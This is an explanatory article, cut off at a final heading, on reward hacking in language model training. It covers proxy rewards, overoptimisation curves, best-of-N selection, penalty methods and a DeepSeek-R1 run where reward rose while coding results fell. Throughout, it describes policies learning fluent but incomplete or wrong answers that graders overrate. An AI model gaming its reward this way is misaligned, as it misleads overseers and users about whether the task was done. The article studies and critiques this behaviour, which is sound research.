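# Reward hacking by fluent but incomplete answers: how reward rises while task performance falls

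## How a reward can rise while the task goes worse

Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour that does not serve the score's purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more of a numerical reward. In 2016, a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same three targets for points and never finished the race. Reward hacking is less obvious in language models. Developers train them using an automatic score, which is sometimes too high for answers that read well but leave out what the question asked for. Training then produces more of these answers, so the average score rises while the share of questions the model gets right falls.

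Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that a score tracks quality well enough early in training but stops doing so later, when training has pushed the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the data behind the score.

### Where the score comes from

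A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt and samples its answer from them. Researchers call the model in this role a policy. To train it further, they need a numerical reward for each answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of that reward: reward models, rule-based checks and judges.

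A reward model is a second neural network that learns to score answers from comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores whose difference predicts the pick. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that answer 1 wins at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula, so the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores. Language models can also serve as annotators. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs that another of its language models had judged four times each, with the answers in random order (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

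A rule-based check uses a fixed procedure to compare the final answer with a known one. In DeepSeek's training on mathematics, the model had to put its result in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. For programming problems, the check ran the code against tests. The model also received a format reward, weighted equally with the reward for passing the check, for keeping its reasoning inside its own tags.

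Developers may prompt a language model to do the grading when a right answer can take many forms, as a proof can. They give this model, called a judge or verifier, the question, the criteria and, if one exists, the reference answer.

Each of these sources measures the task imperfectly. A reward model combines many considerations into one number, and Wang and colleagues point out that easily learned traits, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, can end up determining much of that number. A judge has its own blind spots. A rule-based check covers only the result, not the steps that led to it, and can get even the result wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the programs which extract the final answer sometimes misread it, and that software tests never cover everything. The score is therefore a proxy reward, which training maximises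 in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want, such as a correct and complete answer, and they can usually measure it only in part.

### The update step

Given the scores, an algorithm has to settle which answers become more likely. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same question (16 in DeepSeek's runs), scores them all, and computes for each one

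advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage raises an answer's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The advantage depends on how the answer scores relative to other answers to the same question, not on an absolute standard, so in a group of sixteen wrong answers, the highest-scoring one still becomes more likely.

Many training recipes also keep the policy close to the starting model by subtracting a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward. To measure this divergence, developers draw answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model seldom gave. The penalty is meant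 to keep the policy where the score is most trustworthy, since developers fitted the score to the starting model's answers. But it also slows learning. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent teams have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, but they consider dropping it risky when the score comes from a reward model or a judge.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a policy gives only three kinds of answer to a mathematics question. Answer A is complete and right. The reward model scores it 0.7, and its value on the true objective is 1. Answer B is short and wrong, with a reward model score of 0.2 and a true value of 0. Answer C is a fluent, well-organised derivation that stops before the result. Its reward model score is 0.9, and its true value is 0. These numbers and the shares in the table are invented, but they are enough to produce the whole effect.

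| Stage | Shares of A / B / C | Mean proxy reward | Accuracy | Mean proxy reward of wrong answers | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 / 40 / 10% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Midway | 65 / 5 / 30% | 0.735 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| End | 25 / 5 / 70% | 0.815 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.08 |

Up to the midpoint, the mean proxy reward rises from 0.52 to 0.735, and accuracy, the measure that matters, rises from 50% to 65%. Answer B nearly disappears, which hides the tripling of answer C's share. Between the midpoint and the end, 40 percentage points shift from answer A to answer C. Each point shifted raises the mean proxy reward by 0.002 and lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

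At every stage, the reward model gives right answers 0.7, short, poor answers 0.2 and type C answers 0.9, but the mix of wrong answers changes. At the start, most wrong answers are short and poor, so wrong answers average 0.34 and a high score is decent evidence of a right answer (the correlation between score and correctness is 0.67). By the midpoint, most wrong answers are type C and the average is 0.80. The correlation has already fallen to −0.31, although accuracy is still higher than at the start. By the end, the correlation is −0.40. Someone who had tested this reward model on the starting policy's answers would have called it good, and would have been right about those answers.

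Accuracy rises and then falls because of the update rule. The mean reward starts at 0.52, so A and C are both above average and gain probability at B's expense. This raises the mean. Once the mean passes 0.7, the right answer is below average, and training starts to make it less likely. Shang and colleagues prove a general result of this sort for a simplified class of policies. In that class, an answer that scores below the policy's initial average generally gains no probability, and the policy's average reward never falls during training.

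The weight of a KL penalty determines how far the policy moves along this path. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the formula for the policy that best trades reward against the penalty: each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/λ), where λ is the penalty's weight. For the three answers here, accuracy is 65% at λ = 0.3, which is about the highest on this path. It falls to 40% at λ = 0.1 and 8% at λ = 0.05, while the mean proxy reward rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and then 0.88. A penalty of the right size would therefore have helped a good deal, but a developer can't determine that size from the proxy reward.

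A small error in the reward model can be enough. Gans gives an example with three answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer's reward is only 0.02 higher than the best answer's. Under the starting policy, which gives the worst answer 2% of the time, reward and acceptability are positively related. As the penalty shrinks, the policy nevertheless concentrates on the worst answer, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 towards 0.4.

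Accuracy does not have to rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) computes an example with five answers under best-of-N selection, which involves no training and simply keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward out of N samples. When the scorer overrates two rare answers, true quality climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68 as N grows, then sinks towards 0.10. When the scorer overrates an answer that the model already gives half the time, quality declines from the outset, so a score can fail even on answers the model commonly gives. The same happens in the three-answer example if it starts with 50% A, 5% B and 45% C. The mean is then already 0.765, so A's share falls from the first step. Researchers have measured the rise-and-fall curve in real models many times, but it is one of several possible shapes.

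### When it counts as hacking

The second half of the table shows overoptimisation, where further gains in proxy reward lower the true objective. Reward hacking is a wider term, and papers define it differently. In the broad sense, it covers any gain in proxy reward from behaviour that does not serve the true objective. By that definition, the growth of C from 10% to 30% is reward hacking, even though accuracy was rising at the time.

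*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a stricter test for reward hacking, with two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and the trained policy must then do worse on the true reward than that base policy did. The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the exact opposite of what one wants. In one example, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. Training on it produced cars that blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left drivers stuck on the ramps.

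The three-answer run meets both of their conditions by the end, since 25% is below the initial 50%. If it had stopped at 55%, after falling from 65%, the model would have been overoptimised but still better than the one it started from. In that case, a team that compared only the first and last versions would see an improvement and miss the ten-point loss.

### A constant error and an error tied to a kind of answer

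Suppose the reward model scored every answer 0.3 too high, so that A had 1.0, B 0.5 and C 1.2. The mean at the start would be 0.82 instead of 0.52, and each answer would be as far from it as before. GRPO subtracts the mean, so the reported average reward would be 0.3 too high but the update would not change. The constant may even differ from one prompt to the next, because GRPO compares answers only within a prompt. Wahi makes a similar point about best-of-N, where a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks answers the same way the true reward does, so picking the top one cannot lower quality.

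Suppose only the score of C changes, from 0.9 to 0.1. The mean score at the start is then 0.44. A is the only answer above the mean, and it stays above it until the policy gives nothing else. This single change makes the run abandon right answers instead of converging on them. The problem is overvaluation, in which the proxy reward ranks a kind of answer above better answers.

A score can also be far too high without overvaluation in this sense. If C scores 0.6, that is still far too high for a worthless answer, but A now leads. C becomes more likely until the mean score passes 0.6, and then becomes less likely. Shang and colleagues count such errors as harmful too, because they can slow the rise of the true reward even if they never reverse it. They classify other errors as benign. One is the score of 0.2 for the worthless answer B, which is below the average anyway. Another is a wrong score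 for an answer that the starting policy almost never gives, although their guarantee holds only for a limited length of training, and longer training requires the answer to be rarer. They also prove that some errors help, because a low score for a mediocre answer can keep the policy from settling on it.

Whether the task goes worse as reward rises depends on which answers the reward model overrates, how readily the policy produces them, and whether better answers rank below them. The size of the reward model's average error is therefore a poor guide.

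### What the developer sees

Training computes the mean proxy reward at every step, so developers always have that column of the table. To fill in the accuracy column, they also have to run a held-out evaluation, which tests the model on prompts that were not used in training, preferably with a different grader.

The two halves of that definition, new prompts and an independent grader, detect different failures, as Wahi explains. New prompts show whether the policy has merely memorised answers to the old ones. They do not expose a fault in the reward model, which would again score C at 0.9 on new questions of the same kind, giving the final policy the same 0.815. An independent grader can expose that fault if it does not share the reward model's bias toward fluent text. Every method for detecting the divergence relies on such a grader.

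### What an incomplete answer lacks

Answer C has no result. Other fluent answers reach a result but omit a required part of the task, and some discuss every consideration without making a decision. "Incomplete" covers all of these, and real cases often combine them.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The question is about three people's laundry, and the right answer is 100 pounds. The model's reply lists the given facts in numbered steps, introduces x and y, halves the wrong person's load and gets 50. It also omits the closing line that the prompt requested for the final number. The reward model ranked this reply near the top of 1,000 scored answers. It ranked a brief, correct reply to another question 976th, even though that reply included the closing line. Yu and colleagues conclude that reward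 models can score an answer highly for its verbosity rather than its quality. Two selected examples cannot show how often this happens. The laundry reply also does state a result, so its faults are the wrong answer and the missing closing line more than a failure to finish the problem.

The check needed to catch an omission depends on what is missing. A few lines of code can detect a missing final number. A grader needs the list of required items to find that a report skips one of the five. It is harder still to detect that a page of careful legal discussion never reaches a verdict, because every sentence in it may be true.

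## Controlled experiments in which the truth is known

Researchers need the true value of many answers at every stage of optimisation to fill in the accuracy column of the three-answer table for a real model. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so several groups have built experiments that use a program or a second model to determine the true value of each answer. They can then track the proxy reward and the true objective together.

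### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work copies. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system, and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy answered prompts, and the gold model scored pairs of answers to determine which was preferred. The team produced 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

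The team then optimised against each proxy using two methods, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. They left out the KL penalty in most of the reinforcement learning runs. The gold model scored the results but did not influence them. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

The averages hide what the winning answers looked like. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues list the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy put first as N grew. Some of them, in paraphrase:

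| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, as a structural weakness that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer at N = 10, but at N = 100 it picked a grammatical sentence about swirling air that does not address the riddle. The gold scores for this question fluctuate, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

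### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was 0. Two formulas then fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-N formula, α is the slope at the start, or how quickly true quality rises as optimisation begins. β sets how fast that slope falls as the answers move away from the starting policy's usual ones. In the formula for reinforcement learning, α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. It can't be the starting slope, because the slope of this formula is infinite at d = 0. The team warns that the formula probably fails near that point.

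The best-of-N curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β. The peak height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out, which means four times the KL divergence. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2 and is back at its starting level when d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), its height is β times that distance, and the curve returns to zero e ≈ 2.7 times as far out.

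Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well, which is better evidence for it than a fit made after seeing all the data.

They also offer an interpretation of the two coefficients. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, half a point of gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, and they link this lag to α. They attribute falls in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which the patterns the proxy has learned no longer hold, and they link this failure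 to β. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores as answers get longer. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, they saw policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

The general shape has held up better than the exact formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the truth. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The same rise and fall appears when the reward comes from a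 rubric, a weighted list of criteria.

### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the gains from further optimisation shrank more slowly. Because β changed smoothly, the team could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model would prefer. A coin flip has a loss of 0.693 on this test, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Going through the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, because repetition gave the proxies no new information. Using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

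A larger policy did not make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started at a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

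The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty stopped the run earlier on the same gold-score curve. As in the three-answer example, that helps only if the run stops near the peak. Gao and colleagues add that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings.

They suggest raising the curve by collecting fresh comparisons during training and retraining the reward model. If training covers the total distance d in k equal rounds and the coefficients stay constant, their formula gives an extra gold score of βd log k. They derived this gain from the fitted curve and did not test it.

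KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, but the two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

### The limits of a modelled truth

The gold model, which the experiment treats as the truth, is itself a reward model. It gave the pothole answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so it scored a wrong answer to the riddle above the right one. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect errors that both models make, and a bias toward fluent text could easily be one of them.

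Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimisation in real training, the gap between what annotators pick and what they want. Annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet the request. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the results might not transfer to human judges.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

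Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from its starting point. They prove that the average gain in true reward, however the developer uses the comparisons, is at most

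σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One quantity inside the minimum is the limit set by the KL budget. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and selecting it produces a KL divergence of about log n, so a budget of K allows a gain of about σ√(2K). The other quantity is the limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so they can at most identify the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons get within a constant factor of the upper bound.

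K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one moves the policy further without information to guide it. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more KL divergence. Adding data also helps only a little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt and K is not the constraint, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%.

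To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers, then recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peak clearly grows very slowly with data. The exact form is less certain, since plain log M explained 99.0% and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the team added noise to the labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin.

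The formula describes a ceiling that levels off, not a fall. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate further does no harm. In this model, a fall therefore means that the proxy was estimated poorly from the data. The experiment also used the gold score to find the best N, which a developer without a gold score can't do.

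### A puzzle with an exact answer

When a program can check the answers to a task, researchers do not need a model to stand in for the truth. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a generalised version of the game 24, in which the player combines N given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target K. For the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, one solution is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. A correct solution earns a true reward of 1, sound arithmetic that misses the target earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.

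Their policy was a small model with 124 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on worked solutions until it solved 43.5% of new puzzles. They then sampled ten answers per puzzle and trained a reward model on those answers and their true rewards. The reward model did well on an ordinary test, where using it to pick the best of five answers gave 60% accuracy, against 61.9% with the true reward. It did worse on combinations of N and K that were absent from training, where picking the best of 20 answers gave 12.7% accuracy with the reward model and 26.9% with the true reward.

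PPO on the true reward improved accuracy throughout. With PPO on the reward model, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, even though the team gave a large negative reward to any answer containing a word or symbol to which the starting model assigned a low probability at that point. With neither this restriction nor a KL penalty, accuracy soon dropped to zero.

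Zhang and colleagues print six answers from the unrestricted run. One reaches 22 instead of 24 through three sound steps (6 × 3 = 18, 7 − 3 = 4, 18 + 4 = 22) and has a reward of 3.3. Another ends at 23 and has a reward of 4.2. Both look like solutions but don't reach 24. The four wrong answers score between 1.4 and 4.2, while the two marked as right score 6.0 and 8.9. Wrong answers could therefore earn a good deal of reward, but because each answer belongs to a different puzzle, the samples don't show a wrong answer outranking a right one to the same puzzle. Zhang and colleagues report that late in training the policy tended to settle on wrong answers with moderate to high rewards.

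Even in controlled experiments, the answers marked as right need checking. One of them contains the step 7 − 7 = 1, which would be correct with division, so this is either a misprint or a mistake by the checking program.

The model was tiny and the task artificial, and both are long outdated. But the accuracy of the best of five answers did not predict the collapse. That test used the starting policy's answers, and PPO moved the policy to different ones.

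### Selection without training

Reinforcement learning changes the policy and keeps sampling from the changed version, so it is hard to tell how much of a decline comes from the reward model and how much from the training process. Best-of-N does not change the policy and returns only answers that the starting model produced, so if quality falls as N grows, the cause must be how the reward model ranks those answers.

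Its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the answers that the policy might give by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of N has rank u with density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1 as N grows. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. On a curve that peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, the best N is about 150, and the gold score would return to its starting level only when N reached about 24 million.

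The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Wahi cites a proof that, in general, it gives an upper bound on the divergence. In the three-answer example, best-of-N can at most return answer C every time. Since C had a 10% share at the start, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3, however large N becomes.

### Why a larger N finds larger errors

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N as a case of the winner's curse. When bidders in an auction estimate an item's value independently, the winner is usually someone who estimated too high, and this error tends to grow with the number of bidders. In best-of-N, an answer can come first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and each extra sample is another chance to draw an overrated one.

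As the noise example showed, this alone only makes the winner worse than its score suggests. Accuracy falls only if errors become more common towards the top of the ranking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, accuracy can fall when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

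Suppose, for illustration, that right and wrong answers are equally common, and that right answers have a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Half of the right answers and 31% of the wrong ones score above 1. Above 2, the shares are equal, at 16% each. Above 4, they are 0.13% and 2.3%, so wrong answers outnumber right ones by 17 to 1. Because right answers score higher on average, this reward model would look reasonable on ordinary pairs, but with enough samples to choose from, it would nearly always pick a wrong answer. Wrong answers are likely to vary in this way if some are short and obviously poor while others are fluent and well organised, like answers B and C.

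Reward hacking can occur even when only a small minority of answers are overrated. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy reward match the true reward exactly, except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. With N = 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one sample comes from that top 5%, in which case best-of-N chooses an answer from it. In their runs, the true reward rose and then fell.

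### When the curve has another shape

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes for the true-reward curve, depending on how true quality changes from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. If quality rises all the way up, more samples always help. If it rises at first but falls among the highest-ranked answers, the true reward typically rises and then falls. If quality falls all the way up, any optimisation hurts, so the starting policy is best. If it falls at first but rises near the top, the true reward can decline before it improves, which they call reward grokking.

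They state that the best-of-N curve can change direction only once. This is true if quality itself changes direction at most once along the ranking, but their theorem omits that condition, and the claim fails without it. If quality rises, dips and rises again, the curve can do the same. A developer who sees the first decline therefore can't be certain that every larger N is worse.

Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging with soft best-of-N. Instead of always taking the top-scoring answer, this method draws one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In the experiment with the flawed top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50 onwards, but choosing λ requires true scores for a sample of answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time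 Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the method on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues, whose laundry example appeared earlier, change the score instead. They reason that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it has learned from, so they subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. They call the method caution, and it is a form of pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst where an estimate is uncertain. It has four steps:

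1. Freeze the reward model and read off the numbers that its tenth layer computes for an answer. These numbers are an internal description of the answer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict that description from the same text, using only answers that the policy typically gives. This needs questions but no correct solutions or human ratings.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predicted and the actual description. The second network predicts well only on text like its training data, so a large error marks an unusual answer.
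4. Put the reward and the error on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the reward, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and N up to 512. The second network learned only from GSM8K, the school-level word problems. The other two test sets were MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks. Each table cell gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

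| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone fell nearly 8 points between its best N and N = 512. The penalty reduced the drop to 1.5 points and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they describe accuracy as rising steadily with N under their method, since their figures include the 1.5-point decline. On the other two sets, the penalty did best without the reward model, so adding the reward model's scores lowered accuracy there.

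The size of the penalty matters less than what the second network predicts. On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy was 80% to 81% when the penalty made up 60% to 80% of the combined score, and 72.5% when it made up 20%. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal description, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%. Making the second network more exact did not help, because it also predicted unusual answers well and so was less useful for detecting them.

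The long, wrong laundry reply had a reward in the 99.8th percentile, but with the penalty it dropped to 996th out of 1,000. The brief, correct reply to the other question rose to first. The wrong reply's raw reward was 0.15, lower than the correct reply's 0.31. The wrong reply ranked high without the penalty only because selection compares answers to the same question.

Another case is a loan of $100 at 2% interest a month for three months. The highly rated reply treats the monthly rate as yearly, makes an arithmetic error and arrives at $105 instead of $106. Like the laundry reply, it also leaves out the closing line. Yu and colleagues say that highly rated wrong answers often did not follow the required format. Most of the policy's ordinary answers probably included the closing line, which would make its absence unusual enough to incur a penalty. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore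 come from filtering out badly formatted answers rather than from recognizing sound reasoning better. Yu and colleagues give this filtering as the reason the penalty works on easy problems even without the reward model.

The method also depends on bad answers being rare. If a policy often stops before giving the result, the second network will learn to predict such answers well, so the method will penalize them only slightly. It would probably miss Wahi's example, in which a scorer overrates an answer the model already gives half the time.

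## DeepSeek-R1: a helpfulness reward rises while coding results fall

In the experiments above, researchers created the gap between proxy and truth on purpose, but DeepSeek came across one while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in 2025. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run that used the company's helpfulness reward model. The reward trends upwards while results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, get worse.

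The plot covers about 700 training steps, with a reward axis from 3 to 5. The Codeforces axis shows the share of single attempts that solve the problem and runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the score can't have fallen by much more than eight percentage points. A submitted program has to pass tests, so this score doesn't depend on how well an answer reads. DeepSeek attributes the divergence to systematic biases in the reward model.

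### How DeepSeek built the helpfulness score

As a precaution, DeepSeek instructed the language model that compared the 66,000 pairs of answers to write its own answer first, then correct mistakes in both candidates, favour concise answers and look for missing important information. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner, where the averaged scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of winning and losing answers similar across the whole dataset, although longer answers could still have won consistently on some kinds of question.

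The reward model trained on these pairs had the same architecture as R1, with an added output for the score. All its training prompts were non-reasoning questions, so it never learned from a comparison of two solutions to a hard programming problem. It also scored only the final summary that the user sees. DeepSeek did this to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before the summary, but the score therefore could not reflect the quality of that reasoning.

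### Rules for reasoning, a reward model for the rest

R1's last stage of reinforcement learning mixed several kinds of prompt, and the reward had three terms:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward.

The reasoning reward came from rule-based checks and covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. The general reward covered everything else and combined a reward model's score with a format reward. A separate reward model, trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored the safety prompts. Earlier versions had mixed Chinese and English, so the language reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.

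Under this recipe, programming answers received no reward for sounding helpful. The helpfulness reward could affect them only indirectly, because every prompt updates the same network. *DeepSeek-R1* does not specify which prompts the plotted run used, so the fall in coding results has two possible explanations. If the run followed the recipe, its two curves describe answers to different questions, and habits learned on general prompts carried over to code. If the reward model also scored programming answers, it may have scored polished programs that failed higher than plain ones that worked.

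The curves also don't show why attempts failed. An attempt can fail because it contains no program, because the program is unfinished, or because a finished program is wrong or too slow. Only the first two count as incomplete answers here, and DeepSeek doesn't report how often each occurred or give sample answers or answer lengths. It also doesn't plot a matching run without the reward model. Benchmark scores can fall for other reasons, and in a separate test on a smaller model, DeepSeek found that the language reward alone slightly lowered coding results. The plot is good evidence that reward and coding results diverged, but it can't show that incomplete answers were the cause.

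### A short exposure

DeepSeek limited the harm mainly by using the preference reward late and briefly. It added the general prompts and their reward models only for the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that more steps with this kind of reward may lead to reward hacking. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, including those that score individual steps, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

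The KL penalty could have done little to keep the policy close to the original model. Its weight was only 0.001, and the last stage kept most of the settings from the first, in which DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Penalizing distance from a moving reference slows the policy's drift between replacements but does not limit its total distance from the original model.

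The model's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 over the whole last stage of training, which put the released model ahead of 96.3% of human participants. But that stage included 1,300 steps with no preference reward, so the overall gain could hide a small loss in the final 400.

The largest improvements came on tests of user preference. On ArenaHard, in which a version of GPT-4 compares answers to open-ended questions, the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek had used the ArenaHard prompt format to label the pairs for its reward model, which weakens this evidence. The ArenaHard grader was a different model, but it was given much the same instructions as the labeling model.

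DeepSeek concludes that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable reward. Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that what people like to read is subjective, which makes it an imperfect target for training by reward.

### Rewarding only the format

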